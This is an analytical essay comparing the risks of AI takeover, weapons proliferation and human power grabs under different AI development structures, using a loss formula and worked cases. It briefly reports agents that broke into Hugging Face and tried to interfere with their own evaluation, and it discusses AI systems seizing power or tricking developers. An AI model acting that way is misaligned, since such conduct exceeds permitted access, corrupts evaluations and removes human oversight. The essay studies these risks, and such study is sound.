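80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but its profile of the problem gives no numerical probability. According to the profile, some of the forces behind it, such as AI replacing workers and one developer gaining a big lead, seem "decently likely". The outcome itself is "far from guaranteed", because AI might turn out less powerful than expected, existing institutions might cope, and people who want power might not trust AI enough to attempt a coup with it.

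The profile also covers more than *q*. It is about a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, which could happen through wealth or control of information without any coup. But a coup in one country would not give them that much power, because even the most powerful government today does not control the others. Ruling the world might still be a large step from there, unless that country also led in AI.

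Hadshar wrote this profile and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and Forethought's note on merging, so the agreement between the three is not independent confirmation. There are few others to consult, since 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

None of these works estimates the probability of a power grab under any development structure, whether regulated companies, a national project, a coalition, a UN-led project or open access. There seems to be no published estimate elsewhere either. The nearest figures concern developments that might make a grab possible, but they don't cover who would control the AI. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field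 a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

Anyone who wants a number therefore has to construct it. For several projects, let *r* be the probability that one of them pulls so far ahead that it becomes a monopoly in practice. Let *w* be the risk of a power grab if that happens, and *v* the risk if the projects remain rivals. Then

q = r·w + (1 − r)·v

Suppose *v* is 3 per cent, *w* is 20 per cent, and a planned national project would carry a risk of 15 per cent. If *r* is 20 per cent, *q* for the several projects is 6.4 per cent, and merging them more than doubles the risk. The merger lowers the risk only if *r* is above about 71 per cent. If the accidental monopoly were no more dangerous than the planned one, no value of *r* would make the merger safer. Anyone who argues that a merger would reduce the risk of a power grab therefore has to believe both that a runaway lead is likely and that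 a monopoly designed by a government would be safer than one that a company reached by accident. The world-government note gives some support to the second belief. Whether the first is true depends mostly on how fast an intelligence explosion would be, and on whether a government would make the leader share its models in time.

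## Judging how bad each outcome would be

Even with good estimates of *t*, *x* and *q*, comparing two structures requires judging how bad each outcome would be. The shares *a*, *e* and *b* measure how much worse each outcome would be than the future people could expect if none of the three disasters happened. If that ordinary future is worth 100 and the future under a dictator is worth 40, *b* is 0.6.

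The ordinary future may fall well short of the best one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects the future after that to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. If he is right, and a dictatorship would achieve 5 per cent of the best future, *b* is about 0.5 rather than 0.95, because the dictatorship would be about half as good as the ordinary future. If a dictatorship turned out better than the ordinary future, *b* would be negative.

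### People alive now and people who might come later

The answer also depends on whose losses count. The scores below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Loss to people alive now | Loss to the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and builds nothing of value | 1 | 1 |
| AI kills everyone but builds a civilisation half as good as ours would have been | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI leaves people a comfortable Earth and wastes the rest of the universe | 0.2 | 0.99 |
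| A harsh dictatorship collapses after 50 years | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| A generous dictatorship lasts for ever and bans new ideas | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| An engineered pandemic kills half of humanity | 0.5 | 0.05 |

AI takeover covers the first three rows, so *a* is an average over them. Someone who cares only about people alive now mostly needs to know whether the AI would kill them, while someone who cares about the long run needs to know what it would do with everything else. The person focused on the long run might consider a takeover almost as bad if everyone survived as if everyone died.

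The pandemic's long-run score assumes a 5 per cent chance that civilisation never recovers, and no lasting harm if it recovers. Switching from one view to the other therefore changes *e* tenfold. Giving both views equal weight makes *e* 0.275.

### The average AI and the average person

Davidson argues that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, first because he thinks today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He credits this to their training. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from small selfish acts, but developers can choose what to reward, watch a model constantly and monitor some of its thinking. He admits that developers might accidentally reward a superhuman system for tricking them about how well it had done a task.

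Some commenters on Davidson's note rejected this starting point. One argued that Claude's kindness belongs to a character the underlying system plays, and that the same system can play cruel characters. Another replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. But a third commenter pointed out that taking over the world is very unlike anything in training, so good behaviour up to that moment might not continue after it. Developers could test this only by fooling a model into thinking it had already taken over, and a very capable model might not be fooled.

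### The ones that seize power

The relevant values are those of an AI or a person who tried to take over the world. Most people never would, so the average AI and the average person are the wrong pair to compare.

Davidson first makes this adjustment using variance, the spread of possible values around the average. We know roughly what people want, but we know much less about what future AI systems will want, so their values could be much better or much worse than ours. Suppose the average person scores 0 for moral values and the average AI scores 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for people and 3 for AI. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the average human who does so scores about −2.4 and the average AI about −3.6. The AI is better on average but worse once it has taken over. (The scores are invented and assume bell-shaped distributions.)

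He then qualifies this picture, arguing that whether an AI seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it accepts correction and respects laws and other people's freedom. A takeover would prove that training the AI to be obedient had failed. It would be weaker evidence that training it to have good values had failed, since an AI might care about human welfare and still think it could run the world better than we do.

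How much weaker depends on how strongly the two failures are correlated. If 60 per cent of powerful AI systems have good values, and the rest are twice as likely to seize power, then 43 per cent of takeovers would come from systems with good values. If the rest are ten times as likely, the figure falls to 13 per cent. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, and the estimate of *a* depends heavily on it.

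The same adjustment also makes the human look worse. Davidson expects anyone who seized control of the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and humans are capable of sadism and revenge, which an AI with strange goals would probably lack. But many bad people do harm to get something they want, and a ruler with unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Davidson also thinks a human would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, for example in handling threats, though good AI advice could prevent them.

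Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad, but he doubts one of his own premises because future models may spend most of their later training on automated tasks such as games, software and AI research, with a computer scoring the results. This rewards productivity more than kindness. He imagines a model that hates running late on a task, and an AI ruler with drives like this might fill the universe with activity that has almost no value to people. The amount of training in kindness might also vary by industry, with plenty for an AI counsellor and little for an AI that manages warehouses. He suggests training AIs that write software in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be marked on how they behaved.

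The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to interfere with their own evaluation fit this worry better than they fit his picture of humble, cooperative models. But that is only one incident, and it is little evidence of what such agents would do if they controlled the world.

### Replies to Davidson

One reply, apparently from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, objected to the suggestion that people had neglected the question. He recalled that it was a common topic when he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and that he and others had concluded human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. He still held that view after reading Davidson's arguments, though with significant uncertainty. Davidson leaned the other way, although both men take both dangers seriously.

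The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. An AI built mostly with today's methods might well be kind if it took over, but evhub expected much more training that rewards results to make alignment harder, and takeover both more likely and worse.

This affects how to estimate *a*. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, *t* is 0.05 and *a* is 0.4. If it is hard, *t* is 0.55 and *a* is 1. The simple average of *a* is 0.7, but nearly all takeovers happen in the hard case, so the average loss *when a takeover happens* is 0.95, which is the figure the formula uses. Someone who is optimistic about the typical AI can therefore still put *a* close to 1.

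Another commenter's point supports the opposite conclusion for small changes in *t*. If a safety measure only just prevents a takeover, the AI was only just misaligned, and such an AI is more likely to have kept some human values.

Others thought Davidson had underestimated the risk of extinction, because many goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead to human extinction, while hardly any competent person wants it. Davidson expects AI systems to have goals people can recognise, because humans and AI divide the world into similar concepts. One critic cited a system that learned to identify rulers instead of the tumours its trainers intended. Researchers worked out what that system had learned, so its goal was wrong but still recognisable. The critic accepted this but expected goals to become harder to recognise in more complex systems, though they knew of no strong evidence for that.

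It is also unclear how safe people would be under a human ruler. One commenter argued that a dictator would keep some of us alive because most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, such as wanting their love or fear. Another replied that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, and that an uncaring ruler might prefer them. A third thought a dictator would be most cruel to people nearby and have few strong wishes about other galaxies, which would leave most of the universe in fairly good condition. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as physically possible might want the energy of every galaxy for himself.

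### Does secure power improve people?

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated what would happen if a few people controlled an obedient superintelligence. Before publishing, they privately exchanged drafts for about ten rounds, each revising in response to the other. Both would prefer that nobody build such a system yet.

The pseudonymous cousin_it thinks subjects usually fare worse when rulers have more power over them. King Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, so his character cannot explain the difference. A ruler with AI would not need forced labour but could still harm people, just as the early United States harmed Native Americans even though it did not need them. Even a generous ruler might impose a religion on everyone, or prefer creatures of his own design. Wise AI advice would not stop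 him, because rulers want AI that agrees with them. If several such rulers competed, the ones who spent least on ordinary people would probably win.

Herd replies in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that rulers have mostly caused suffering through fear, greed and ignorance. Many monarchs faced torture and death if they lost power. Leopold wanted rubber, and the United States wanted land. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd argues that a ruler whose superintelligence kept him safe, rich and well informed would have none of these problems, and could make everybody wealthy while giving up almost nothing.

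Herd thinks secure power "probably purifies". He argues that most people have more empathy than sadism, and he expects a ruler with centuries to reflect and honest advice on request to grow kinder and wiser. He puts the probability of good or very good results at 90 to 99 per cent and of very bad ones at 1 to 10 per cent, though he says his uncertainty is large.

One critic replied sharply to Herd's reading of history, saying that someone who tortures people for a small profit is not an innocent victim of incentives, because a decent person would turn down the profit. Herd's main example, the Russian nobility, supports the critic to some extent. Nobles could have eased their serfs' lives with little loss of comfort, and mostly did not. Herd concludes that they valued their serfs' welfare slightly, and that slight concern is enough when generosity requires no sacrifice. That concern would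 be enough for a ruler to provide food and medicine, but not to protect other people's freedom when it conflicts with something he wants, such as a world that shares his faith.

The selection problem is worse than Herd's figures suggest. He puts malevolent people at less than 1 per cent of humanity, and accepts that they are over-represented in positions of power. If the true figure is 1 per cent and they are 11 times as likely as others to seize the world, they would make up 10 per cent of world rulers, the top of his range. If they are 20 times as likely, they would make up 17 per cent. Those multipliers are guesses, but neither seems absurd for a crime that takes so much ruthlessness. Herd replies that decent people might also take over if their AI convinced them that the alternative was disaster.

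Another commenter doubted that comfort leads to moral growth, since people often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives. Given unlimited time, even a small yearly chance that Herd's ruler asks for honest criticism would be enough, unless he first asks for something that ends the process, such as a change to his own mind that makes him permanently content. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent for the good request and 4 per cent for the bad one, the good one comes first only about a third of the time, however long he lives. Even a physically safe ruler may crave admiration. Herd accepts this concern, but thinks the easiest way to win people's admiration would be to treat them well.

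Herd is right that no past ruler had this kind of security, so we cannot settle the question from history. But the people psychologists have studied did not have it either, and Herd admits that this research supports his view only indirectly. There is too little evidence on either side to justify 90 to 99 per cent confidence.

### How long could a dictatorship last?

Dictators die, their heirs quarrel, and foreign armies or new technologies bring regimes down. A regime with an illustrative 2 per cent chance of falling each year has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a one in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. If dictatorships cannot reduce their risk that far, they do little harm to the long-run future.

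In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such stability possible. They mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has three steps:

1. *Preserving the goal.* A regime could store an AI that understands its founder's aims in detail, or perhaps a digital copy of the founder's mind. It could keep copies in many places and use error correction, the method that keeps computer files intact, to prevent the data from degrading.
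2. *Carrying it out.* AI workers could replace officials who have their own ambitions. For important decisions, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which had had no chance to change its mind, or take a majority vote among several. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted from the original aims, the chance that most of them have drifted is under 1 per cent.
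3. *Preventing interference.* A regime with unchallenged military and economic dominance could watch everyone closely enough to stop them building dangerous weapons, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

Voting among the copies protects only against random drift, not against an argument that would change every copy's mind. The regime could respond by banning the kind of thinking that leads to such arguments, even if this meant ending progress in philosophy.

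Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a dominant institution with no serious rivals could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. A dictator who controlled only one country would probably face serious rivals, so his rule might not become permanent.

Herd's optimism requires the ruler's control to be locked in, because Herd thinks security is what would improve him, but the ruler's values must stay open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think this combination is possible, since perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they could not later alter. Herd admits that in the short term a ruler might surround himself with flatterers, order his AI to flatter him too, and commit further to bad decisions. Over centuries, he expects honest advice to prevail, but a ruler who had banned it would first have to lift the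 ban.

A commenter on Davidson's note thought nearly all human takeovers would be easier to recover from than AI takeovers, because humans can die or change their minds. Davidson replied that a human ruler would ask his AI how to make his power permanent. The commenter agreed, but still thought a human would be easier to influence than a superintelligence. That seems right and is one of the better reasons to put *b* below *a*.

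The estimate of *b* must also cover the same outcomes as the estimate of *q*. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value and a temporary one 5 per cent. If *q* counts every successful AI-enabled coup, and only 40 per cent of them lead to permanent dictatorship, *b* is 0.35. If *q* counts only the coups that lead to permanent dictatorship, *b* is 0.8. Using 0.8 with a *q* that counts every successful coup would greatly exaggerate the danger.

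### Outcomes worse than extinction

An empty universe contains neither joy nor torture, so a ruler who kept billions of people alive to punish them would push *b* above 1.

Cruelty is one of the few points on which a human ruler looks clearly more dangerous than an AI. A commenter on Davidson's note pointed out that people hurt each other out of revenge, envy, religious conviction, sexual desire and ideas about justice. Making people suffer would not help with most goals an AI might have. A partly aligned AI may be an exception. It might care about keeping people alive but misunderstand what is good for them, which could be worse than not caring about them at all.

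Even a small chance of extreme cruelty can dominate *b*. The table uses Herd's range for very bad outcomes and assumes all other dictatorships are worth 80 per cent of the ordinary future. The columns compare how bad a cruel future is with how good the ordinary one would have been. Apart from Herd's range, the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of a very bad outcome | As bad as the ordinary future is good | 4 times as bad | 10 times as bad |
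|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | *b* = 0.22 | *b* = 0.25 | *b* = 0.31 |
| 10 per cent | *b* = 0.38 | *b* = 0.68 | *b* = 1.28 |

So someone could accept Herd's probabilities and still think a power grab worse than extinction. The 4 and the 10 come from MacAskill, who estimates in draft work that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. This weight applies to equal amounts of suffering and happiness, so the right-hand column describes a ruler who produces as much suffering as the ordinary future would have produced happiness. That would take deliberate effort on a vast scale. If a ruler tormented a few thousand enemies while everyone else lived well, that would be terrible, but it would not change *b* much.

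MacAskill suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing the worst ones, partly because he expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create something terrible.

Spreading power does not remove the danger. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a future in which groups with different values trade with each other, and warn that threats could cancel or outweigh the benefits. One group might threaten to create something another group hates unless that group pays, whereas a sole ruler would have no rivals on Earth to threaten him.

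### Do many people make better use of the future than one?

Even if a dictator is neither cruel nor stupid and everyone alive is comfortable, the future could still be much worse than if many people had shaped it.

MacAskill calculates that, with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 per cent of the best one, removing every threat to survival would gain 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72 per cent. Raising their value from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat. He lists reducing the concentration of power among the promising ways to improve surviving futures, and hopes for a society in which many moral views can flourish and many futures stay open. He is less sure that anyone can do much now to improve surviving futures, and considers this the best argument against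 making that the top priority.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, offers a reason why many people would choose better than one. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could spend it on a private project, such as simulations of themselves, or on something they all value, such as new civilisations full of happy people. They care a thousand times more about their own private projects, so without an agreement nobody funds the civilisations. If everyone agrees to fund them, each person gives up one galaxy's worth of private projects and gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards. A dictator with the same preferences would have nobody to make this deal with, so he would spend every galaxy on his own projects.

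A second example has $100 trillion to spend and ten billion people, who care five billion times more about their private projects than about the shared good:

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who cannot coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

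If only the shared good counts, a dictatorship is no worse than the middle row but loses all the value in the last row. Spreading power therefore helps only if people can also cooperate, and Forethought doubts that voluntary deals would be enough. Everyone would like others to pay for the shared good, and with advanced technology people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about it, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought prefers a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and does not support a world divided among many independent rulers.

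How concentrating power affects funding for shared goods depends on what people want. If people always give the same fraction of their wealth to shared goods, it makes no difference how many of them hold power. If each extra dollar spent on private projects brings less satisfaction than the last, a dictator may fund more shared goods than many people who cannot coordinate, because his private desires are closer to satisfied. If everyone's private desires have a firm limit, he may also fund more than people who can coordinate, since only one person has to be satisfied first. A dictator might also fund shared goods if he saw his choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe would choose, and cared about the results there.

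The values people share may not be good, either. If they all agreed to punish wrongdoers too harshly, as they might, cooperation would make the future worse. The paper is best read as showing one way a selfish but harmless dictator could waste nearly everything, not as evidence that he would.

Some people would object to dictatorship even if it produced an excellent future, because they think people have a right to govern themselves. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future needs a just process as well as a good result. Anyone who thinks it does should raise both *a* and *b*, since an AI ruler and a human dictator would both deny people that right.

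### Ranges for *b* relative to *a*

None of these works gives a numerical estimate of *b* divided by *a*. The ranges below are judgements about what a reasonable person could believe under different assumptions. All rows but the last concern the long-run future.

| Assumptions | *a* | *b* | *b* ÷ *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI ruler creates almost nothing of value, and secure power makes most human rulers kinder | 0.95–1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.4 |
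| An AI ruler creates little of value, and a human ruler is permanent, selfish or dogmatic but seldom cruel | 0.9–1 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.5–1 |
| An AI ruler keeps many human values, and seizing power selects for bad people | 0.5–0.8 | 0.7–1 | 0.9–2 |
| An AI ruler creates nothing of value, and a human ruler has a substantial chance of causing suffering on a vast scale | 1 | 1.1–2 | 1.1–2 |
| Only people alive now count, and an AI ruler would probably kill them | 0.6–0.95 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.1–0.8 |

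The first row is close to Herd's view and the third to Davidson's. For someone who cares about the long run, a ratio between about 0.3 and 1 seems most reasonable. Most AI takeovers would happen in worlds where alignment had proved hard, so *a* should be near 1 even if today's models are kind. Human rulers would probably want at least some things that other people value, and these rulers are more likely than AIs to change their minds.

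A ratio above 1 also requires believing either that AI systems can disobey us and still share most of our values, or that the danger of deliberate cruelty is large enough to outweigh all the milder dictatorships. The first belief would become more plausible if models trained mainly on automated tasks still behaved well when nobody was checking. The second depends partly on who gets the chance to seize power.

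## Working out which risk dominates

Two people can agree on *t*, *x* and *q* and still choose different structures, because they disagree about how bad a power grab would be. The four cases below use illustrative numbers in the loss formula to show where that disagreement changes the choice. In each case, *a* and *e* are 1, meaning that AI takeover and a proliferation catastrophe would each destroy all of the future's value. In the first three, merging several projects into one raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.15.

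### Four worked cases

In case 1 there is no risk from proliferation, several projects carry a 10 per cent risk of takeover, and a power grab is as bad as a takeover, so *b* is 1. With several projects, the loss is 0.10 from takeover plus 0.045 (0.90 × 0.05) from power grabs, or 0.145 in total. If merging them removed takeover risk entirely, the single project's loss would be 0.15, all from power grabs, so even a project with perfectly aligned AI would be slightly worse than the projects it replaced. If merging only halved takeover risk, which is more realistic, the loss would be 0.193.

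Case 2 changes only *b*, which falls to 0.5. The loss with several projects is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.1225. The loss with a single project is *t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.075, which is smaller only if *t* is below about 0.051. The merger therefore has to cut takeover risk roughly in half, which is a large reduction but no longer an impossible one.

Case 3 adds proliferation. Merging cuts *t* from 0.10 to 0.08 and *x* from 0.05 to 0.02.

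| Structure | Takeover | Proliferation | Power grab, b = 1 | Total, b = 1 | Power grab, b = 0.5 | Total, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.021 | 0.171 |
| One project | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.135 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.168 |

Several projects are clearly better than one if a power grab is as bad as a takeover, but one project is slightly better if a power grab is half as bad. The two options are equally good when *b* is about 0.54. Three points of the merger's benefit come from proliferation and two from takeover. If foreign developers caught up and published their models anyway, so that *x* stayed at 0.05, one project would be better only if *b* were below about 0.23. The threshold would be about the same if *x* fell as planned but *e* were only 0.05, the long-run score given earlier to a pandemic that kills half of humanity.

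Case 4 keeps these values of *t* and *x* but assumes that a single project always ends with one person ruling the world unless a takeover or a proliferation catastrophe happens, so *q* is 1. The loss is 0.10 + 0.90 × *b* with one project and 0.15 + 0.0425 × *b* with several. One project is therefore better only if *b* is below about 0.058, meaning that the ruler would have to preserve, on average, more than 94 per cent of the ordinary future's value.

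Herd, who is unusually optimistic about such rulers, gives a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad outcomes under them. His range is a probability, while *b* is an expected loss, so the fact that 0.058 lies inside the range doesn't show that he should find case 4 a close call. The two are equal only if a very bad outcome destroys all of the future's value and every other outcome is as good as the ordinary future. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, the worst outcomes involve suffering on a vast scale, which could push the loss above 1. The good ones range from nearly ideal to a world where everyone is happy but locked into somebody's traditional values. If very bad outcomes have only a 1 per cent chance and destroy everything, but all the others fall 5 per cent short of the ordinary future, *b* is 0.0595, which is already too high.

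Herd could answer that a thoughtful ruler might do better than the ordinary future, which would lower *b* or even make it negative. He would also reject the comparison in case 4, because the alternative he fears is wide access to AI that can invent weapons and build better AI. If that alternative had a *t* of 0.20, an *x* of 0.30 and a *q* of 0.05, a guaranteed dictatorship would be the better choice with *b* as high as 0.46. His view also depends on takeover risk, since he says he would be undecided between the dangers of proliferation and concentrated power if badly misaligned AI were not a concern.

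### How easily the answer changes

A small change in takeover risk would reverse the result in Case 1. If the risk under several projects were 10.6 per cent instead of 10, a single project that eliminated it would be the better option. The table shows how low takeover risk would have to be under a single project for that option to match several projects, with *x* at zero and *q* rising from 0.05 to 0.15 as before.

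| Takeover risk under several projects | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Impossible | Impossible | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | Impossible | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 0.106 | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| 0.40 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.388 |
| 0.60 | 0.553 | 0.578 | 0.592 |

With *b* at 1, the merger has to remove 47 per cent of the takeover risk if that risk starts at 0.20, but only 8 per cent if it starts at 0.60. Someone who thinks takeover is likely can therefore support a merger that reduces the risk only slightly. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should oppose nearly any merger, unless they think a power grab would be much less bad than a takeover.

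The size of the rise in *q* matters just as much. In case 3, one project is the better choice for any *b* up to 0.54. If its power-grab risk were 0.20 instead of 0.15, that limit would fall to 0.36, and at 0.30 to 0.22. At 0.10, one project would be better even if a power grab were slightly worse than a takeover. The design of the project can therefore matter as much as its effect on safety.

### Hadshar, Davidson and their critics

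Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which places them near the top of the table. They also expect the merger to do little about takeover, and think the future could lose much of its value if power is concentrated, so their estimates weigh against the merger. In Forethought's note, their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", but they say the overall effect is very unclear.

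They list seven ways they could be wrong. Five of these correspond roughly to inputs in the formula, so we can work out how wrong they would have to be. The table starts from case 3 with *b* at 1, where several projects win, and changes one input at a time. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from the note.

| What they may have got wrong | Input | Value in case 3 | One project wins if it is |
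|---|---|---|---|
| Only a single project can be secured well enough | *x*, several projects | 0.05 | above 0.095 |
| Regulation fails to stop Western companies racing | *t*, several projects | 0.10 | above 0.145 |
| China speeds up less than the United States, so the American lead grows | *t*, one project | 0.08 | below 0.03 |
| Robust rules make a single project share access and prevent coups | *q*, one project | 0.15 | below 0.103 |
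| Takeover or proliferation matters much more than concentrated power | *b* | 1 | below 0.54 |

The other two doubts are about the options themselves. The first is that a really good version of a single project might become available, or the likely version of several projects might be bad. The second is that centralisation might be inevitable, which would leave no alternative to compare it with.

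In the third row, takeover risk under one project would have to fall by more than half, the largest proportional change of any row. The fourth row looks easier because cutting *q* by a third would be enough, but Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing plan for doing that.

One critic in the discussion of Forethought's note thought the reasoning made sense but depended entirely on a low probability of takeover, since people cannot abuse power that an AI has taken. The critic also argued that if superhuman AI follows soon after human-level AI, what matters is how good the leading project is, and the number of projects close behind hardly matters. They did not want a defence official or a company to control humanity's future forever, but they preferred almost any group of humans to an AI.

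Hadshar replied that their estimate was lower than many people's but higher than many others'. She said that even a much higher estimate would not settle the question, because a merger might worsen the race with China. She also thought it was not obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

The critic is right that much depends on *t*, but Hadshar's reply is also sound. If several projects had a 60 per cent risk of takeover and merging them raised it to 62 per cent, the single project would be no better even if it had no power-grab risk.

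Another commenter, who works on alignment, had started a similar post but stopped weighing the benefits of a national project when they considered who would run it. They expected Trump to appoint someone who would neither understand nor care about the dangers, and thought everyone would die unless alignment turned out to be ridiculously easy. Some people disagreed with the comment, and it concerns one president, but it shows that fear of AI takeover can be a reason to oppose a merger.

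In a later reply one of the note's authors, apparently Davidson, said that other conversations had made him more worried about race dynamics. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. This makes sense if the first rival does most of the work of preventing a power grab, while further rivals mostly add to the race. Suppose *x* is zero, *b* is 1, and the other inputs are as follows:

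| Number of projects | t | q | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.218 |
| Two | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.154 |
| Six | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.174 |

Merging six projects into one and keeping all six separate would both be mistakes here. Much of the published argument is about only those two options, and may leave out a better one.

### Other positions on the same scale

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that people exaggerate how permanent AI takeover would be. Extinction is irreversible, but an AI that disempowered people without killing them might later treat them differently after changing its values or meeting aliens. She agreed with the interviewer that this kind of takeover might be about as bad as rule by a small group of humans.

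Suppose that each of those would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value, and that half of all takeovers lead to extinction instead. Then *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8. With the probabilities from case 1, a single project would have to cut takeover risk from 10 per cent to below 0.8 per cent, so she would still oppose the merger.

Naam goes further and calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how the government had lied to its citizens, and he thinks people with that background tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. He would change his mind if a model "by itself" could pose a material extinction risk. That condition excludes misuse by people, so it concerns *t*, not *x*.

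What he would count as material is less clear. With *b* at 1 and *q* rising from 0.05 to 0.15, even a merger that ended all takeover risk would be worthwhile only if that risk had been above about 10.5 per cent. If he thinks a power grab would be worse than extinction, his threshold should be higher. So he could come to believe that the risk of extinction is 3 per cent, which most people would call material, and still reasonably prefer several projects.

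In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrating power could reduce other risks. But it points out that the struggle to become the sole developer could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful people more willing to gamble. It concludes that the net effect on other AI risks "isn't clear". It also denies that the only choice is between benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe, because regulation, international coordination and technical progress might deal with the other risks without concentrating power.

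The profile mentions that war between great powers would be impossible if one country held all power, a benefit the formula leaves out. In case 3 with *b* at 1, this benefit would have to reduce expected loss by more than four points to change the result. However, an American merger would leave China and other powers in place, and the race to become dominant might itself start a war between great powers.

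### When each risk decides the choice

With *a* and *e* at 1, one project beats several when

(fall in t + fall in x) × (1 − old q × b) > (1 − new t − new x) × (rise in q) × b

The left side is the value saved by preventing takeovers and proliferation catastrophes, minus what power grabs would have destroyed in those same futures. The right side is the extra loss from power grabs in the futures that avoid the other two disasters. In case 3 with *b* at 0.5, the left side is 0.049 and the right side is 0.045.

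Takeover risk decides whether to merge the projects if takeover is likely under several projects (a high *t*), merging would remove a reasonable share of that risk, and a human ruler would be no worse than an AI. If merging would instead make takeover more likely, a high *t* is a strong reason to keep the projects apart.

Proliferation can decide the question in the same way. Suppose several projects have a *t* of 0.10 and an *x* of 0.30, and merging them would not affect *t*. With *b* at 1, the merger would have to cut *x* by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile. Whether an American merger could reduce *x* that much depends on how much of the danger comes from foreign developers catching up.

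The risk of a power grab decides the choice when merging would do little to reduce the other two risks. If *t* and *x* don't change at all, the left side is zero, so any rise in *q* makes the merger worse as long as *b* is above zero. If merging lowers *t* and *x* somewhat, the risk of a power grab can still decide the choice when the rise in *q* is large and the resulting dictatorship would be both permanent and bad.

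In some cases, the risks may not conflict. A footnote in Forethought's note describes a merger that would reduce the concentration of power. If competing American companies would otherwise get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, a slower merged project might leave China strong enough to prevent that. If the merged project was also safer, the merger would lower both *t* and *q*. Hadshar and Davidson give this little weight because so many things would have to be true at once.

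### Mistakes in the weighing

The most common mistake is to look at how large a risk is instead of how much the decision would change it. In case 1, takeover accounts for 69 per cent of the loss when there are several projects, but merging them is still wrong. Supporters of a merger make this mistake when they don't estimate how much it would reduce the risk of takeover. Opponents make it when they describe how terrible a dictatorship would be without estimating how much more likely the merger would make one.

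Arguments about where to work can also cause confusion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar points out that far fewer people work on power concentration than on extinction risk from AI, so it could be a hundredth as important and still be a competitive choice of career. That may be right, but it concerns how much difference one more person can make. The shortage of people working on power concentration gives a legislator choosing between structures no reason to multiply *b* by a hundred.

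It is usually easy to spot a comparison between the best version of one structure and the worst version of another, because one side gets a list of safeguards and the other gets a list of failures. In case 3 with *b* at 1, if good design keeps the single project's *q* at 0.05, its loss falls to 0.145, almost five points lower than the loss with several projects. But a government able to design such a project could probably regulate companies well too. If good regulation brought the several projects to a *t* of 0.07, an *x* of 0.03 and a *q* of 0.03, their loss would be 0.127, again lower than the single project's.

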